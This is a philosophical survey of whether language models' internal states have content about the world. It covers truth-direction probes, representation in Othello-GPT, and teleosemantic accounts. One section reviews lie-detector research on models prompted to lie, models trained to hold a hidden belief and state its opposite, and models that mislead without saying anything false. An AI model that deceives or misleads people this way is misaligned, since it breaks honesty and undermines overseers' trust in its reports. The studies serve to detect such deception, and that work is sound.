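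Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for simple word embeddings. They show that years, which do not repeat, should form an open curve, and that a linear probe should recover positions in time or space from such vectors. The predicted shapes match both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that produces the circle of fifths from the way chords occur together in music. The statistics of a language model's training text are therefore enough to explain the presence of a circle or a smooth map inside it.

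### The world behind the text

The natural reply is that geography explains these statistics. Memphis and Nashville turn up in the same paragraphs because they are near each other, so they share roads, weather and local news. On this view, a model that learns the pattern has learned an effect of geography, and it is misleading to say that the structure belongs to text instead of the world.

Karkada and colleagues provide some support for this. When they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, the circle survived, because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. They model this by supposing that a hidden variable t, the time of year, affects how often people use each word:

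P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the time of year when word i is most common, and g is largest when t is close to tᵢ, so the association between any two words depends only on how far apart in the year they peak. The circle therefore reflects the actual cycle of the seasons, which is a common cause of thousands of word choices.

The reply explains how information about the world gets into text, but it does not show that a model represents the world. The word counts that Louwerse and Zwaan took from newspapers also reflect geography, yet few people would say that a table of word counts has beliefs about Memphis. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall in the same way. If a language model differs from the table, it must differ in how it uses the information, so the weakness of the evidence from edits matters a great deal here.

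The structure in text also does not always come from the world. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the co-occurrence of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicts where the cities lie in Middle-earth. The pattern exists because Tolkien kept his invented geography consistent. A more accurate version of the reply is that text takes on the structure of whatever its writers were keeping track of, which is often the world and sometimes a story.

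Real geography also differs in some cases from what word associations suggest, and Barenholtz recommends testing models on those cases. French Guiana is in South America but shares a language, a currency and many institutions with France, so word associations should place it closer to Europe. A model that placed it beside Suriname and used that position in its answers would be following real geography more closely than word associations. But "Suriname" also appears near "French Guiana" in text, so deciding which structure the model represents would still require asking, as Williams does, which one explains the model's success.

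## Directions that separate true from false statements

Truth, unlike colour or location, applies to statements on any subject. "Denver is in the United States", "seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" and "the Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" are all true, though they share neither topic nor wording. If one direction in a model's activations separated such statements from false ones on the same topics, the model would seem to register whether things are as each sentence describes them. To do that, it would apparently need states with content about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Truth is therefore a promising case for philosophers who argue that models trained on text have states about the world.

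Writers seldom label their sentences true or false, so it is not obvious why a language model would learn to tell them apart. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggest that the distinction helps it predict text. A writer may well follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" with something about other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer to show how a model could learn this distinction. In its training text, true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model quickly memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

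### A classifier for true statements

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, roughly half of them false. They made most of the statements from tables. For example, they took "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from one row, then made it false by substituting a number from another row, giving "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each statement through a language model and trained a small network with three hidden layers to classify the statement as true or false from the model's activations. They always tested the network on a topic they had left out of its training.

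Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA-2 7B at the best of five layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on BERT's activations. OPT also scored 54% when they showed it a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether statements were true. To check for memorisation, they shuffled the labels at random. The classifier then scored 62.5% on its own training data, compared with 86.4% with the correct labels.

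OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62. So the classifier's scores did not simply reflect sentence probability.

A classifier could, however, do well on these statements by detecting how closely two names are associated, rather than whether the statement is true. A true statement such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" pairs names that often occur together. The false statements were made by swapping in a value from another row of the data table, which usually breaks up the pair. Negated statements can test which of the two the classifier detects, because "Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba" is false but keeps the association.

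### Adding the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
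| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The scores in the middle column are below chance because the classifier tended to give a negated statement the correct label for the original, as it would if it were responding to association. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the original, un-negated versions of the test statements. Accuracy was still not much better than guessing.

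### Looking for consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had meanwhile proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a statement and its negation by attaching the answers "Yes" and "No". A probe reads the activation for each and outputs a probability that it is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many pairs:

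L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids inconsistency by always outputting 0.5. Here is the loss for four possible readings of the question about cats.

| p⁺, cats are mammals | p⁻, cats are not mammals | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
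| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same loss, although they give different answers about cats. The method can sort statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so their scores cannot fall below 50%. A probe could also get a loss of zero by giving 1 to everything that ends in "Yes" and 0 to everything that ends in "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No".

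Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. One test put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each new one. This cut the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations apparently still held the right answers when its output was wrong. The misleading examples mostly didn't reduce the other models' accuracy, so this evidence comes from a single model.

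Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with plain sentences and their negations. At one layer the loss fell to 0.003, but accuracy was only 56.8%. The probe's output averaged 0.990 for sentences without "not" and 0.012 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect the negation, which the subtraction step was meant to hide. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the weakness more generally. After the method removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the next most prominent one may also be something other than knowledge.

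More varied data might fix the problem with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann also have a conceptual objection. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. On such statements, being true coincides with being commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, so a probe trained on the labels could pick up any of these. Dropping the labels and relying on consistency does not help. For any property P that a statement x might have,

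Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be just as consistent as a probe for truth.

The information a probe extracts from a model may not be what the model believes. Similarly, someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them.

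### Directions that transfer between topics

Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed the experiments in *The Geometry of Truth* partly in response to these failures. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with negated versions of the first two, and used them to study the LLaMA-2 models. A negated statement can be probable but false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 for the Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negated versions.

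Their simplest probe uses the direction from the average activation of the false statements to that of the true ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled statements about Spanish translations as true or false more than 95% of the time. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets where probability and truth conflict. Neither association nor probability seems to explain both results.

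The shared direction is clearer in the largest model. The directions separating true from false statements were opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in the 13B model, but the same in the 70B model. Across successive layers of the 13B model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were first opposite, then at right angles, and finally roughly the same.

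Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use the direction. They first copied activations from a prompt ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada into one that made the same claim about Chicago. Copying the activations at the end of the sentence changed whether the model called the claim true, so they intervened there in the main experiment. Each prompt in that experiment contained two translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a third for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones.

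Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose D averages 0.7 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, a gap of 1.5. If the edit raises the average for false statements to 0.475, it closes 1.275 of that gap, so its effect is 1.275/1.5, or 0.85. An effect of 0 would mean that the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean that the model labelled edited false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones.

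| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities could thus change a model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. But a direction learned from text that states no facts also had large effects (last row), which weakens the result. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability nearly coincide for these translations. The negated translations would have made a better test. The experiment also confirms that how accurately a direction classifies statements is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Logistic regression, a standard probing method, was trained on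 the same statements about cities. The direction it found classified the translations about as well, but its effects in the 13B model were only 0.33 and 0.52.

### Two directions instead of one

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) suggest why the early probes failed on negations. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions in models from several families. True statements lie on the same side of a general direction whatever their wording, but the sides swap along the second direction when a statement contains a negation.

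Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for each direction, and the second varies more than the first. A probe trained on the two statements without "not" would learn the direction (1, 2), which gives these scores.

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 |
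| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong, much as Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier usually did. When the probe is trained on all four statements, the second numbers cancel out. The average true activation is then (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the probe uses only the first number and is always right. On this account, the early probes failed because of what they had learned, and the models could still have had a general representation of truth.

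A probe built on this idea labelled 94% of simple statements correctly. *Truth is Universal* also reports about 95% accuracy on scenarios in which a model lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. Bürger concedes that the general direction may be a combination of other features that happened to correlate with truth in all of these tests.

### Conversations, personas and trained liars

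Later tests varied the context in which a statement appears. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, ran eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave half the answers as their usual assistant persona and half while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play a character, so that a probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart.

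To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers set truth against three other properties:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contained questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, so another wrong answer became more probable than the right one.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt described a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who might or might not say so.
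- **Compliance.** The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. But a new linear probe, trained on both elementary facts and answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three and did best on the characters' answers. So at least part of the problem again lies in how researchers train probes.

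*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models whose prompts gave them a reason to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. In a harder test on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82%, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about models' beliefs.

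Some criticisms of lie detectors do not count against a truth direction. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. This is a problem for detecting deception, but a state that tracks truth should not change because a true statement is misleading.

### Four standards for a belief

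Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether such a state is a belief, each of which a state can meet to different degrees. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats identifying a model's beliefs and other attitudes as a research programme of its own.

The first criterion is accuracy. Where a model ought to have true beliefs, most of the beliefs researchers decode should be true, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which has to start from obvious matters such as whether it is raining. The evidence is good for simple, settled facts, but it is inherently limited on disputed questions, where people most want to know what a model thinks.

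Coherent beliefs must be roughly consistent and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A model that believes "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also believe "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the same method should work on sentences joined by "and". The first probes failed badly, but probes trained on both plain and negated statements do much better. Even a probe that labels many separate sentences correctly could still be incoherent, for example by rating "A and B" as more probable than A.

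Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that one way of decoding should work for every subject. They present this as a practical requirement, since a model could track truth differently for different topics, but researchers would then struggle to find its beliefs on a new one. The transfer from numbers to Spanish is strong evidence of uniformity across topics, but the evidence across settings is much weaker, given the results for long conversations and models trained to lie.

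The last standard, use, has the least support. It requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief when working out what to write. Marks and Tegmark's edits changed how models labelled statements when the prompt asked for a label, which is a narrow task. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. Researchers tell a model that it is raining and ask it to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If they edit its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend the newspaper. True beliefs are as useful for lying as for being honest, so the right output depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that this makes use harder to test for beliefs than for grammar or an Othello board.

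Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave aside reference, symbol grounding and communicative intention, so a model's internal state could meet all four of their standards without settling the dispute with Bender and Koller. The standards help determine whether a model treats "Paris is in France" as true, but not what makes its internal state about Paris.

### What else the direction might track

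The truth direction may still turn out to track what people commonly say, what is likely to come next, or what an honest and well-informed speaker would say. The first two are facts about text, so either would favour the sceptic. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model makes another text-based reading plausible. If the direction arises because true statements occur together, it may partly track whether a passage comes from a reliable source.

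Some statements would tell these readings apart.

| Statement | True | Commonly said | Likely in context | An honest, informed speaker would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Humans have exactly five senses" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "The city of Paris is not in France" | No | No | Yes, once the text reaches "not in" | No |
| "The Moon landing was filmed in Hollywood", from a model playing a conspiracy theorist | No | No | Yes | No |

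The evidence counts against likelihood as a full explanation of the direction, since Marks and Tegmark's probes work on negated statements and von Klinski and colleagues' new probe passes their likelihood test. It is harder to rule out that the direction tracks what people commonly say. It cannot track only common statements themselves, because few people have ever written that seventy-four is larger than sixty-one, but it could also track what follows from them. Testing this would require many popular misconceptions that the model can demonstrably identify as false, and Marks and Tegmark deliberately used only uncontroversial statements.

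The first and last columns of the table are identical, so none of these statements can separate truth from what an honest, informed speaker would say. Von Klinski and colleagues' data cannot do so either, because they count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model's usual assistant persona consistently says, and they removed every question that this persona got wrong. Their new probe might therefore track what that persona would say. An assistant persona cannot fully explain the findings for OPT-6.7b, which was not trained as an assistant, but its activations could still reflect what a knowledgeable writer would say.

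A story about a mistaken speaker would be more informative. Suppose Ann leaves a key in a drawer, and Ben moves it to a shelf while she is out. When Ann returns, she sincerely says that the key is in the drawer. The model's internal state should mark her statement as false if it tracks truth within the story, but as true if it tracks what an honest speaker in her position would say. Editing the state would test this further. If the state represents where the key is, the edit should change where Ben finds the key but not what Ann says.

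Even this would not separate truth from what a fully informed speaker would say, since such a speaker would know about the shelf. Finding a falsehood that all of a model's training text repeats would not help either. If the direction marked the falsehood as true, the model might have a false belief about the world, or an accurate representation of what well-informed people say. The probe reading would be the same in both cases, so deciding between them depends on what the state is supposed to do.

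## From information to content: use, function and the possibility of error

Smoke carries information about fire, but unlike a belief that there is a fire, it can't be mistaken, even when it comes from a stage machine. Anyone who infers from a successful probe that an activation has content therefore has to explain what makes the activation more like the belief than like the smoke.

On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p if p has a probability of 1 given that state and certain background conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a state can carry information in this sense only if p is true, which leaves no room for error. Looser definitions require only that the state make p more probable. But smoke makes fires, barbecues and stage machines all more probable, and the definition doesn't single out one of them as what the smoke is about.

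Othello shows how serious this problem is for probes. The moves so far determine who owns the disc on E5. An activation therefore carries exactly as much information about who owns that disc as about whether the list of moves is one of those that leave the disc with the player about to move. Even a perfect probe cannot show that the activation is about the disc rather than the list of moves.

### Information, use and error

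Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds two conditions to information and proposes ways to test all three. She treats a model as two parts that meet at some layer. The earlier layers turn an input s into an activation h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. A task D is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property Z, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if

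1. they carry information about Z,
2. the model uses this information to perform D, and
3. an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

In one of her examples, BERT has been fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If that is right, a probe should be able to decode parts of speech from the activations, and erasing this information should make the model's judgments worse. The activation at "waltzes" should also cause later layers to treat the word as a verb, so changing that activation to represent a noun should make the model accept the sentence.

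Harding counts an activation as incorrect if it leads the later layers to process an input as though it had a label it lacks. This can happen because something goes wrong in the earlier layers, or because the inputs have changed since training. Some philosophers would count only the first case as misrepresentation.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps an information condition nearly identical to Harding's and something close to her use condition, but drops her condition about error. Harding wants representation to explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. The paper objects that neither explains anything alone. The chess models support this objection, since an attack could make them play illegal moves while a probe still decoded the right board. A failure is therefore not always a sign of misrepresentation. But without the possibility of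 error, it is unclear what would distinguish a representation from something like smoke, which carries information about fire and can happen to influence other things. Harding presents the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a full definition.

Her framework also leaves open whether content concerns the world or text, because the researcher stipulates the task. The same activation can be wrong about capital cities if the task is to name them, and about words if the task is to predict the next one.

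### Five conditions, several models

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Main evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world | Probes read the board from Othello-GPT |
| Causal power | These states help produce the output | Edits to Othello-GPT's board change its moves |
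| Reasoning | The states interact as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning | Othello-GPT copes with impossible boards; GPT-4 judges what counts as a mop much as people do; a small network learns to add |
| Structure | Relations among states mirror relations among things | Colour words in BERT and similar models; colours and directions in GPT-3 |
| Selection | A selective process produced the states | Training keeps weights that reduce errors |

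The reasoning condition comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and the evidence for it is the most varied. In Musker and Pavlick's mop study, GPT-4 read stories about an object and judged whether it counted as a mop. Like people, it gave more weight to the object's shape and how someone used it than to why someone had made it. Musker and Pavlick saw only GPT-4's answers, so they did not conclude that it has an internal causal model. The addition study examined the inside of a network trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised the training examples and later learned to place numbers on a circle and add them by moving around it.

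These findings come from half a dozen systems, and the last row of the table rests on an analogy with evolution, not an experiment. The evidence therefore does not show that any single state meets all five conditions.

### The disc on E5

A single Othello square is a good place to check. Suppose a game starts from the usual layout, with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at F5, which turns the disc on E5 black, and white replies at D6, which turns the disc on D5 white. This leaves white discs on D4, D5 and D6 and black discs on E4, E5 and F5. It is black's turn, so the disc on E5 is "mine", and black can legally play any square from C3 to C7. If the disc on E5 were white, C3 and C7 would no longer be legal, but E6 would be, because a black disc there would trap the white disc on E5 between it and the black disc on E4.

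There is strong evidence that the model's internal states carry information about the board, since linear probes can recover the contents of the squares almost perfectly. There is also good evidence that these states affect the model's predictions. For example, changing the internal label for E5 to "yours" should make the model add E6 to its predicted moves and drop C3 and C7. When Nanda and colleagues made changes like this in many positions, the model's predictions matched the altered board with very few errors.

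The evidence for reasoning is weaker. Going from "E5 is yours, E4 is mine and E6 is empty" to "E6 is legal" looks like an inference. But a person who believes it is raining can use that belief to choose a coat, cancel a picnic or tell a lie, while the model's state for E5 has only one known use, working out moves. Researchers have also traced much of this work to narrow rules for particular squares. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves doubt that modelling Othello is enough for a world model, because its rules work much like a grammar.

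The structure condition concerns relations among many states, so it hardly applies to a single square. The studies of colours and directions cited for it are not about Othello-GPT.

Selection is harder to assess. Training adjusts weights, but the states that are supposed to have content are activations. This is probably not a serious problem, since evolution also shaped the genes that build an eye rather than each firing of its cells. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the objection that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower error. They reply that what matters is that both processes have a clear goal. But the goal of Othello-GPT's training was to predict the next move in a transcript, so it is not obvious that the state for E5 has the function of tracking a disc.

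Selection matters because without it the model may be unable to get E5 wrong. Suppose that after some unusual sequence of moves the state is "yours" although the disc is mine. We would naturally call this a mistake, but we could also say the state correctly represents that either the disc is yours or the sequence is one that confuses this model. The probe results and edits fit both descriptions. Training history favours the first description, because responding to confusing sequences in this way made the predictions worse and so cannot be the reason that training kept the state.

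### A function of carrying information

Theories that explain content through functions are called teleological or teleosemantic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, their proponents usually identify an item's function with whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Hearts make a noise as well as pumping blood, but animals still have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. (On other accounts, the purposes of designers or users can also give something a function.)

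Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this approach to language models in the version of their paper published in February 2026. A system's internal states refer to something in the world, they argue, if they meet two conditions:

- **Causal-informational relations.** The states carry information about the thing because of causal connections, which may be indirect.
- **A history of selection.** Some process of evolution, learning or training has given the states the function of carrying that information.

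Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both conditions. They can also respond in error, as they do when people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there in the Kanizsa illusion.

Language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how people learn from testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned from others who had dealt with it. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a state can carry information about something that didn't cause it. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading. Both replies are convincing, but they establish little, since even a table of word counts carries information about cities.

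The second condition implies that two networks with identical weights can differ in whether their states are about anything. If an untrained network's random weights happened to match those of a trained chatbot exactly, the two would give the same answers, and every probe and edit would produce identical results in both. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless deny that the untrained network's states would be about anything, because no process selected them. If this theory is right, interpretability experiments can identify states that might have content, but establishing that they do requires knowing the training history.

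### What training selects for

Even for animals, it is hard to say exactly what a state has the function of tracking. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past. According to the philosopher Karen Neander, a toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving things. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, describes a frog's task as catching flies or something nutritious, since snapping persisted only because it brought in food. For a language model, text is like the small dark shape and the world is like the food. But frogs that caught pellets instead of flies went hungry, whereas a model trained to predict text is not penalized for repeating a common falsehood.

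At each step of this training, the loss is

L = −log p(next token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true. If training selects only for likely text, the functions of the resulting states may be purely textual.

*Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory 2026) develops a view of this kind for the fixed word vectors of Word2Vec. Mallory argues that each vector describes facts about the contexts in which its word appears, so a bad vector for "Warsaw" would be wrong about how people use the word, not about the city. He also holds that the vectors are what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe something and direct action. A standard example is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there.

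Mallory's account shows that a state can have a function, and be capable of error, while being only about text. But as Mallory notes, Word2Vec has no attention and no fine-tuning. It cannot build a representation of a board from a sequence of moves, or of a situation from the words of a sentence, so states in a transformer could have functions that Word2Vec's vectors lack.

The usual reply is that a model may track the world as a means of predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next word is easier to predict with some grasp of physics. Evolution favoured animals that reproduced, but the function of a heart is to pump blood, because that is how hearts helped animals reproduce. Similarly, a state inside a model could have the function of tracking the board even though training rewarded only correct tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw the same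 distinction between a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, and the ultimate functions that prediction may serve.

They also offer a reason to expect such states. The same fact can appear in text in many ways. Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 sentence patterns that mention a country's capital. A model could memorise all 200,000 sentences, or it could learn the 200 facts and 1,000 patterns, which takes far less storage. Training should therefore favour states that track the facts behind the sentences.

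This argument shows that training favours compact states, but it doesn't show what those states are about. The 200 compact items could be facts about countries or associations between pairs of words, such as "Poland" and "Warsaw", and both take the same storage. The argument is stronger for Othello, where the compact state is a board that the tokens never describe. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this limit. In their 2026 summary, they describe the argument from text prediction as more tentative and most plausible in domains with strict formal rules.

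### When Poland moves its capital

Williams gives an example that separates the two possible tasks. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has not spread, so most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has not been retrained and also answers "Warsaw".

| The model's task | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
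| Name the capital | Success | Failure |
| Predict the likeliest next word | Success | Success |

The model's weights and its answer stay the same throughout. Whether the answer becomes a mistake depends on the model's task, which Williams thinks is determined by its training. Prediction training strengthened whatever made likely continuations more probable, so a model with only that training still succeeds at its task. In training on human feedback, people reject false answers for being false. A model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, and if it does, "Warsaw" is now wrong.

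Coelho Mollo and Millière also treat feedback as their most straightforward argument for content about the world. They imagine judges who choose the more accurate of two answers, and a method called direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

The judges preferred answer w and rejected answer l. The model now gives them probabilities π(w) and π(l); before this stage, it gave them π₀(w) and π₀(l). β sets how strongly the changes count, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If β is 1 and the model has not yet changed, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of "Warsaw" and halves that of "Kraków", the bracket becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

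The formula contains only the probabilities of texts. Its connection to Poland comes through the judges, who preferred the answer "Warsaw" because it is Poland's capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this connection enough, because the states that survive do so by helping the model give true answers. An occasional false answer does not count against this, since a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

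But prediction training also connects to the world through people, since most writers put "Warsaw" because it was the capital. Judges can also be mistaken: in Williams's story, a judge who had not heard the news would prefer "Warsaw", and feedback would reward the false answer just as prediction does. Feedback training differs from prediction training in what the judges are trying to do, and in whether truth usually explains their choices. If judges often prefer answers that merely sound confident, it is less clear that training selects for truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects where the training emphasised factual accuracy.

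They also respond to the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training could give a model's states content. They reply that content doesn't require impressive abilities, since very simple animals can have internal states that are about things. This seems right, but their best argument relies on training with human feedback, and the best evidence comes from models that had none, namely Othello-GPT, BERT, GPT-Neo and the base versions of Llama-2. The claim that the boards, colours and maps researchers found in these models have content therefore depends on the more tentative argument from prediction. A map that a model developed during prediction training might acquire a new function if feedback later preserved it because it helped the model give true answers. To show this, researchers would have to follow the same map through both stages of training.

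Williams thinks a model could have internal states about the world even if its task is prediction. A model continuing the words of someone who is bad at geography might start from the real capital and deliberately change it, or it might rely only on which words go together. To find out which, he suggests using cases where the real capital differs from the city most often paired with the country. Australia may be one, since text may mention it more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which change helps more. A change helps a model trained only to predict text if it raises the probability the model gives to the text that actually occurs, and it helps a model trained on feedback if it leads to more true answers.

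By this standard, Chen and colleagues' edits to GPT-Neo's map were inconclusive for two further reasons. The researchers scored the model on whether it named the right country, although its training had rewarded only likely text. They also did not compare the real map with a rival map based on how often words occur together.

In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest a third possibility, which is that a model's states have "alien" contents. These would track features of the world that matter for prediction but would not match human concepts.

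### Whether representations can be grounded at all

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the assumption, which underlies this whole discussion, that grounding is a property a representation can have or lack. He argues that it is something organisms achieve by dealing with their surroundings. A cat tracking a mouse is already connected to the mouse, without language and, on his view, without any internal state that could be true or false. A child who has stroked and chased cats is connected to them in the same way before learning the word "cat", which then becomes linked to that experience. A language model learns how people use the word but has no experience to link it to.

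Cojocariu also argues that functions cannot fill this gap. Teleological theories are persuasive about frogs because a frog that fails to detect flies correctly starves. Training instead evaluates a language model by the quality of its text. Human raters know about the world, but the model receives only their scores for pieces of writing. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is borrowed from the raters. He accepts that real fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights. But a frog's detector stops responding when the fly goes away, and nothing in the model depends on fires this directly.

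Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their words soon change meaning, because "outside" is now a deadly vacuum and "heavy" things weigh much less. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written by the settlers. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself.

The example is very close to Williams's, but being out of date does not show that a state has no content. A Pole who emigrated before the capital moved and has heard no news since will also keep saying "Warsaw". Her belief has not been updated, but it is still about Poland, which is why it is now false. Cojocariu can reply that her words, unlike the model's, began in experience. The dispute is then about whether content has to begin in experience, and he says that better probes could not settle it.

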